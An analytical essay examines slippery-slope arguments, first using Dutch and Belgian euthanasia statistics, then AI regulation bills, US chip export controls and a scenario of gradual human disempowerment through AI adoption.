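### Euthanasia in the Netherlands and Belgium

Euthanasia, the ending of a patient's life by a doctor at the patient's request, is one of the few subjects on which researchers have decades of data. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that a doctor who performed it could have a valid defence, and an Act setting out the conditions came into force in 2002. Belgium legalised euthanasia in the same year. Opponents say that both countries have slid, by which they may mean that there are more cases, that more kinds of patient qualify, or that doctors more often kill people who haven't asked to die.

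The number of euthanasia cases has risen. Dutch doctors reported 1,815 in 2003. In 2025 they reported 10,341, or 6.0% of all deaths, according to the Dutch health ministry's briefing *Aanbieding RTE jaarverslag 2025* (Ministerie van VWS, 2026). These figures include assisted suicide, in which the patient takes the drug. In Belgium, the Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia (2026) counted 4,486 cases in 2025, which was 4% of deaths and 12.4% more than the year before.

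Some of the rise in reported Dutch euthanasia cases reflects better reporting. Doctors reported about 18% of cases in 1990 and about 80% in 2005. The real number has risen too. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which check every reported case, wrote in their report on 2023 that the precise reasons were unknown, but they thought changing views about patients' autonomy played a part. The law may have encouraged those views, or the views may have led to both the law and the rise.

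Whether the rise counts as a slide depends on what people expected of the law. Someone who accepted euthanasia only as a rare exception may well think 6% of deaths is too many, but someone who thinks every competent patient in unbearable suffering should have the choice will not see a higher number as harmful in itself.

### More patients who qualify

The case for a slope is stronger for eligibility. Belgium's 2002 euthanasia Act covered adults and legally emancipated minors. In 2014, parliament extended it to other minors who understand what they are asking for, are suffering physically and are expected to die soon. People who had warned in 2002 that children would be next were right. The extension depended on the first Act, although parliament could have included children from the start. Belgian doctors have reported only seven cases involving minors since 2014, including one in 2025. Even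 seven is too many for people who object to any euthanasia of children, but those who feared it would become common have so far been wrong.

In the Netherlands, it is harder to separate new rules from wider use of old ones. Den Exter (2025) writes in *Euthanasia Review Report* that the euthanasia Act was initially aimed at physical suffering and has gradually been extended to other kinds. But the Supreme Court had already accepted in 1994, in the case of psychiatrist Boudewijn Chabot, that the source of the suffering need not be physical. The Act itself allowed euthanasia from the age of 12, with parental consent for the youngest, and gave legal force to written requests by patients who later lost the capacity to decide. In 2020, the Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on such a request from a patient with advanced dementia.

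These cases are still a small part of the total, and they haven't all become more common. Ministerie van VWS figures show that euthanasia cases for psychiatric conditions fell from 219 in 2024 to 174 in 2025, and among people under 30 they fell from 30 to 19. Cases involving dementia rose from 427 to 499, but 492 of these patients could still decide for themselves. In Belgium, euthanasia cases among patients not expected to die soon rose from 932 to 1,117. The law had covered such patients since 2002, so this rise didn't require a change in eligibility.

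We also need to count places that went little further than the first step. Oregon has allowed doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill adults since 1997. It has shortened the waiting period for some patients and dropped its residency requirement, but it still requires a prognosis of six months or less. Legalisation can therefore last for decades without the extensions that Belgium adopted.

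### Killing without request

The most serious claim is that accepting euthanasia leads doctors to end the lives of patients who haven't asked for it. Official reports of euthanasia can't test this, because a doctor who had broken the law would have good reason not to file one. Dutch researchers have therefore repeatedly sampled death certificates and sent the doctors who signed them anonymous questionnaires, asking whether they gave a drug to hasten death and whether the patient had explicitly requested it. Researchers in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, have used the same method. Agnes van der Heide and colleagues published the Dutch results together in 2017, and Kenneth Chambaere and colleagues published the Flemish ones in 2015.

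| Place and year | Euthanasia, share of all deaths | Life ended without explicit request, share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1990 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Netherlands, 1995 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Netherlands, 2001 | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Netherlands, 2005 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Netherlands, 2010 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Netherlands, 2015 | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Flanders, 1998 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Flanders, 2001 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
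| Flanders, 2007 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Flanders, 2013 | 4.6% | 1.7% |

The British legal scholar John Keown regards the Dutch experience as proof of a slope. In *Euthanasia, Ethics and Public Policy* (2002), he emphasises the first survey, in which 0.8% of deaths meant about 1,000 people in a single year. The Dutch guidelines required an explicit request and a report to the authorities, and doctors often ignored both requirements. Keown also thinks the slope follows from the reasoning behind euthanasia. Doctors don't grant every request, so they must be judging that death would benefit some patients and not others. If so, it could equally benefit a patient who can't ask. A supporter of euthanasia can answer that it is justified only when the patient is suffering and has requested it.

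Penney Lewis, also a legal scholar, replied in "The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia" (2007) that a count of such deaths doesn't show that legalisation caused them. To show causation, we would need to know how common they were before legalisation and whether they are more common in countries that allow euthanasia than in countries that don't.

The Netherlands has no survey from before 1984, so an early rise could have gone unrecorded. After 1990, however, killing without request became less common while euthanasia became more common, contrary to what Keown's argument implies. Flanders has figures from before its law. The rate of killing without request there fell by half between 1998 and 2001, so the Act of 2002 can't have caused the drop. The rate then changed little while euthanasia increased.

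Comparisons between countries are less clear. Van der Heide and colleagues surveyed six European countries in 2001 and 2002, and found that doctors had ended life without an explicit request in 0.60% of deaths in the Netherlands. Among countries where euthanasia was illegal, the figure was 0.67% in Denmark, 0.23% in Sweden and 0.06% in Italy. Medical customs and doctors' candour may differ as much as the laws do. On the whole, Lewis has the stronger argument about what doctors do, because nothing in these figures shows that legalisation made killing without request more common.

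Keown has a better case about what the law permits. In 1984 the Dutch Supreme Court excused doctors because their duty to preserve life conflicted with their duty to relieve suffering. That conflict can arise even when the patient cannot ask for death, and in the mid-1990s Dutch courts used the same reasoning to acquit two doctors who had ended the lives of severely ill newborns. The government set up a review procedure for such cases in 2007 and extended it in 2024 to children between 1 and 12. Lewis argued that this slide depended on the defence the Dutch courts had chosen, and would be less likely where the law rests on the patient's own request. Belgium's Act rests on the patient's request, and its 2014 extension to children still requires the child to ask.

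## Slippery slope arguments about AI: regulation, chip controls and loss of human influence

Researchers have decades of surveys on euthanasia but only a few years of bills, vetoes and rules on AI. These show which way AI policy has moved, but rarely why. The record is still long enough to test some predictions and to see whether the causes they depend on are present.

### Regulation

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the website of his firm, a16z, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote, "The slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability." He was writing about limits on speech, not all AI rules. He argued that any framework for keeping even terrible material, such as hate speech, out of what AI systems produce will lead to censorship of whatever officials and activists dislike, because these groups will keep demanding additions once the framework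 exists.

Fortune (2023) noted that Andreessen gave no example of such censorship going too far in AI. His evidence came from a decade of social media, where the trend has since partly reversed. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on speech. Andreessen also concedes that every platform will restrict some content, such as incitement to violence. But if any restriction makes B inevitable, B will happen whatever we decide, so its badness is no reason to refuse A. His argument would have been more useful if he had said that broad, vague restrictions get extended more than narrow ones.

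In the same essay, Andreessen says he thinks some AI executives want regulation because licensing would create a cartel of government-approved companies, protected from start-ups and free open-source models. He compares this to the American banking reform of 2010, after which, he says, the biggest banks grew even bigger. This isn't a slippery slope argument, because the harm comes from the first rule. It would become one if he added that the protected companies would then lobby for stricter rules that only they could meet.

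The first big test was California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to publish safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as a biological attack, and be able to shut their models down. According to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), supporters said that most developers had already promised to do such things voluntarily, but much of the industry fought the bill.

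The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, could think of only one good explanation for this. Opponents might see the bill as a "stalking horse" and expect that, once the law recognised fears of an AI catastrophe, the people who held them would go on to kill the whole industry. He replied that the same argument would defeat any AI regulation.

His reply works against opponents who say they would accept some other AI law. It doesn't show that they are wrong about the slope, since a danger shared by all AI laws would still be a danger. But laws differ in how much they would help legislators who later want a stricter one. A new agency would give those legislators a trained staff, while a law that only makes companies liable for harm they cause would not, so someone could consistently oppose the agency and support liability. Some supporters of the bill did hope for further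 steps. One of Aaronson's readers wanted it to pass so that "the next iteration can build upon it".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The policy writer Dean Ball approved, but in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he warned that governments were drifting towards paperwork for every use of AI. Each new requirement takes officials little effort, so it is "all too easy to lay on yet another disclosure form". Vague terms help the requirements spread. American policymakers, for example, count casinos and ballparks as "critical infrastructure". Newsom had already ordered companies that wanted state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

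Ball also saw a risk in the veto. Some of the bill's disappointed supporters were considering joining unions and other critics of AI in backing a much broader bill. If they had done so and won, the veto would have led to a broader law than the one it blocked.

In fact the next bill, SB 53, was narrower. It mainly required large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that companies opposed it as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned legislators that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, looked like a simple requirement to check that new development wouldn't harm the environment, but it led to lawsuits that have held up housing for years. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, supported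 SB 53, saying it would formalise what AI companies were already doing.

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) is a good example of a real slippery slope, but the forces that expanded it don't carry over easily to SB 53. In 1972 the California Supreme Court extended CEQA from public works to private projects that need a permit, and a wide range of people can sue to enforce it. Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that fails to report. A later legislature could change that, but it would have to do so openly.

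Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so California has now followed the first two votes in Volokh's camera example, where the slide came only at the third. SB 53 might make a stricter law slightly easier to carry out, since a regulator who wanted to approve models before release could start from the safety documents that companies now have to write.

The European Union has loosened some AI rules and tightened others. It has postponed most of the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. But since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). This tightening is not an example of a slippery slope, because the Act had set the date for these powers when it became law in 2024.

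Three major proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is close to the licensing that Andreessen feared. None of the three was law in early December 2026. If one passes, opponents of SB 53 may feel vindicated, but they would still need to show that the California law helped it pass. A serious accident could persuade Congress to pass the same bill whatever California had done.

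### Chip controls

One rule has more clearly followed another in compute controls, the rules on who may buy, hold or use the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a long-term expansion of US controls since 2022, with interruptions:

| Date | Event | Direction |
|---|---|---|
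| October 2022 | The government begins a series of limits on advanced chips for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The new administration says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| May 2025 | Members of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act, to track exported chips | Proposal |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

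Before the November rule, Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips could still rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. Now exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and its allies have mostly objected to tracking itself, not to what might follow it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns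 for the Act, says prototypes already run on H100 chips. Nvidia also argued in an August 2025 blog post that remote off-switches in chips would help hackers.

None of these objections is a slippery slope argument, but the same facts can be used to make one. A would be a system for tracking exported chips, and B would be a system in which governments monitor what people do with powerful chips or decide who may run them. Andreessen wrote in his essay that a ban on AI would require "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers", but he didn't predict that limits on chip exports would lead to one.

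Evasion has clearly driven some of the steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing limits through data centres in third countries. The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling, and Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at a December 2026 Senate hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

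On an enforcement-need slope, however, evasion has to persuade people who would not otherwise have supported the stricter rule, as it may have persuaded Taft during Prohibition. Foster already supported stricter rules. Reuters reported before the Act's introduction that he wanted regulators both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act covers the tracking, and he now plans a stricter bill to achieve the second aim, under which an advanced chip could connect only after a check that its operator had a licence. The government's aim of keeping computing power from China hasn't changed since 2022 either. So the sequence looks like trial and error in pursuit of a fixed aim, with evasion determining what the next rule covers.

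Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, is more likely to have changed his mind. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he first signalled support for stricter chip bills in December. His endorsement alone doesn't show that smuggling persuaded him.

Whether tracking would also start a cost-lowering slope depends on the method. The Act would allow inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, or signals from the chips. Inspections add nothing to the chip that a later law could use, like street cameras that don't work with face-recognition software. But if a chip has to report its location whenever it comes online, it would be fairly cheap to make it wait for permission as well. Officials could also use a registry of owners to find whom to inspect, as they could with guns.

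Some of this is becoming cheaper without the Act. Nvidia already sells software that can indicate which country a chip is in, and Faisal reports that it will require some cloud companies abroad to use it. The more of the system Nvidia builds anyway, the less the Act adds to the chance of B. Monitoring what people compute would also need different technology, because a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. The remote-access rule may matter more, since it gives data centres a reason to find out who owns their largest customers. A later government could want those records for other purposes.

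Supporters of the Act point out that it mandates no particular technology and covers only exported chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that the option of on-site audits protects data centres that are not connected to the internet. These limits make a cost-lowering slope less likely, but they could make an enforcement-need slope more likely. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so smugglers could move the evidence before inspectors arrive. If they do, Congress will hear arguments that only a signal from the chip itself can work. Legislators who want only tracking could adapt Volokh's idea for red-light cameras and state in the Act that it gives nobody the power to switch chips off.

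By 4 December 2026, Scott's approval had cleared the way for congressional leaders to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two other measures would go with it, one banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and the other restricting sales of the machines that make advanced chips. None of the three was law yet, and negotiators had already softened the rules on servicing those machines. The government was also still allowing case-by-case sales to China of H200 chips, which are one generation older than Blackwell.

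### Loss of human influence

Aaronson thought a law like SB 1047 would make the most difference if the dangers of AI crept up on people gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that might happen. People and institutions hand over work and decisions to AI a little at a time, until humanity can no longer influence its own future. A is any one handover, B is the permanent loss of influence, and the main driver is competition. Kulveit and colleagues predict a slide if nothing stops it, though they don't call this a slippery slope argument.

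The argument starts from the observation that institutions serve people fairly well partly because institutions need people. Wages make up about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it. People also influence institutions deliberately, for instance by voting or going on strike, but being needed protects them even when they make no such effort. If AI could do nearly everything institutions need people for, better and more cheaply, that protection would disappear.

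Each decision to hand a role to AI may look sensible, because whoever makes it gets the benefit while everyone shares the loss of human influence. Suppose a company lets AI choose its suppliers and saves money. A rival that insists on human approval for every order is slower, and loses business until it does the same. Students notice and stop training for the job, so the next company that wants a human buyer can't find a good one. Meanwhile, a tax office automates its work and becomes faster and less corrupt, and a lonely man finds an AI companion with endless patience.

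Walton's heroin example has a similar structure, because the daughter can stop at first but can't tell when she will lose that ability. In the AI case, people would lose the means of turning back. Strikes by workers nobody needs would have little effect. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens, as is already true of some governments that live on oil revenue. AI police could stop protests before they grew. Using one institution to repair another may not help much. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on it more than it depends on them. If it regulates culture to protect them from manipulation by AI, it gains power over what they read and hear. Kulveit and colleagues are fairly close to Andreessen on this last point.

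The comparison with oil states gives the argument some support, but it also suggests a limit. Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil, and has remained one. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive when a government stops depending on ordinary taxpayers. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the police, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state barely needs its people.

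Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People interpret their situation, form movements and resist, so he expects reversals and serious social conflict rather than the steady drift that Kulveit and colleagues foresee. There were signs of such resistance in 2026. Newsroom America mentions growing opposition to AI and data centres around the American midterm elections, and a lawsuit by advocacy groups seeking to halt development at five leading AI companies.

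Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answered "not necessarily", because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Opposition in 2026 comes from people who can still vote, strike and refuse to buy. It is evidence that the process would not go unnoticed, but weaker evidence that people could reverse it after losing most of that leverage.

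The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there will be more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects depend on how fast people and organisations can adopt it, and that adoption is much slower than improvement in the laboratory. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to be rebuilt around the new machines. Slow adoption would let people find mistakes in one hospital or office before all the others copy them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects arrive.

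This is a good reply to anyone who expects a sudden collapse, but only a partial one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose slide could be slow. Slow change gives people time to correct mistakes they can see. A hospital will notice if its software misdiagnoses patients, but it has no reason to notice that it has become slightly less dependent on doctors, because its results may have improved. Someone has to add up many such changes to see the slide, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions.

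The share of US income that goes to workers had been stable for over a century when they wrote. A large and lasting fall would support their argument, though it wouldn't show that people had also lost political influence. The claim that handing tasks to AI is hard to reverse is easier to test on a small scale. A company or public agency can give a task back to its staff for a month and see whether they can still do it and what it costs.
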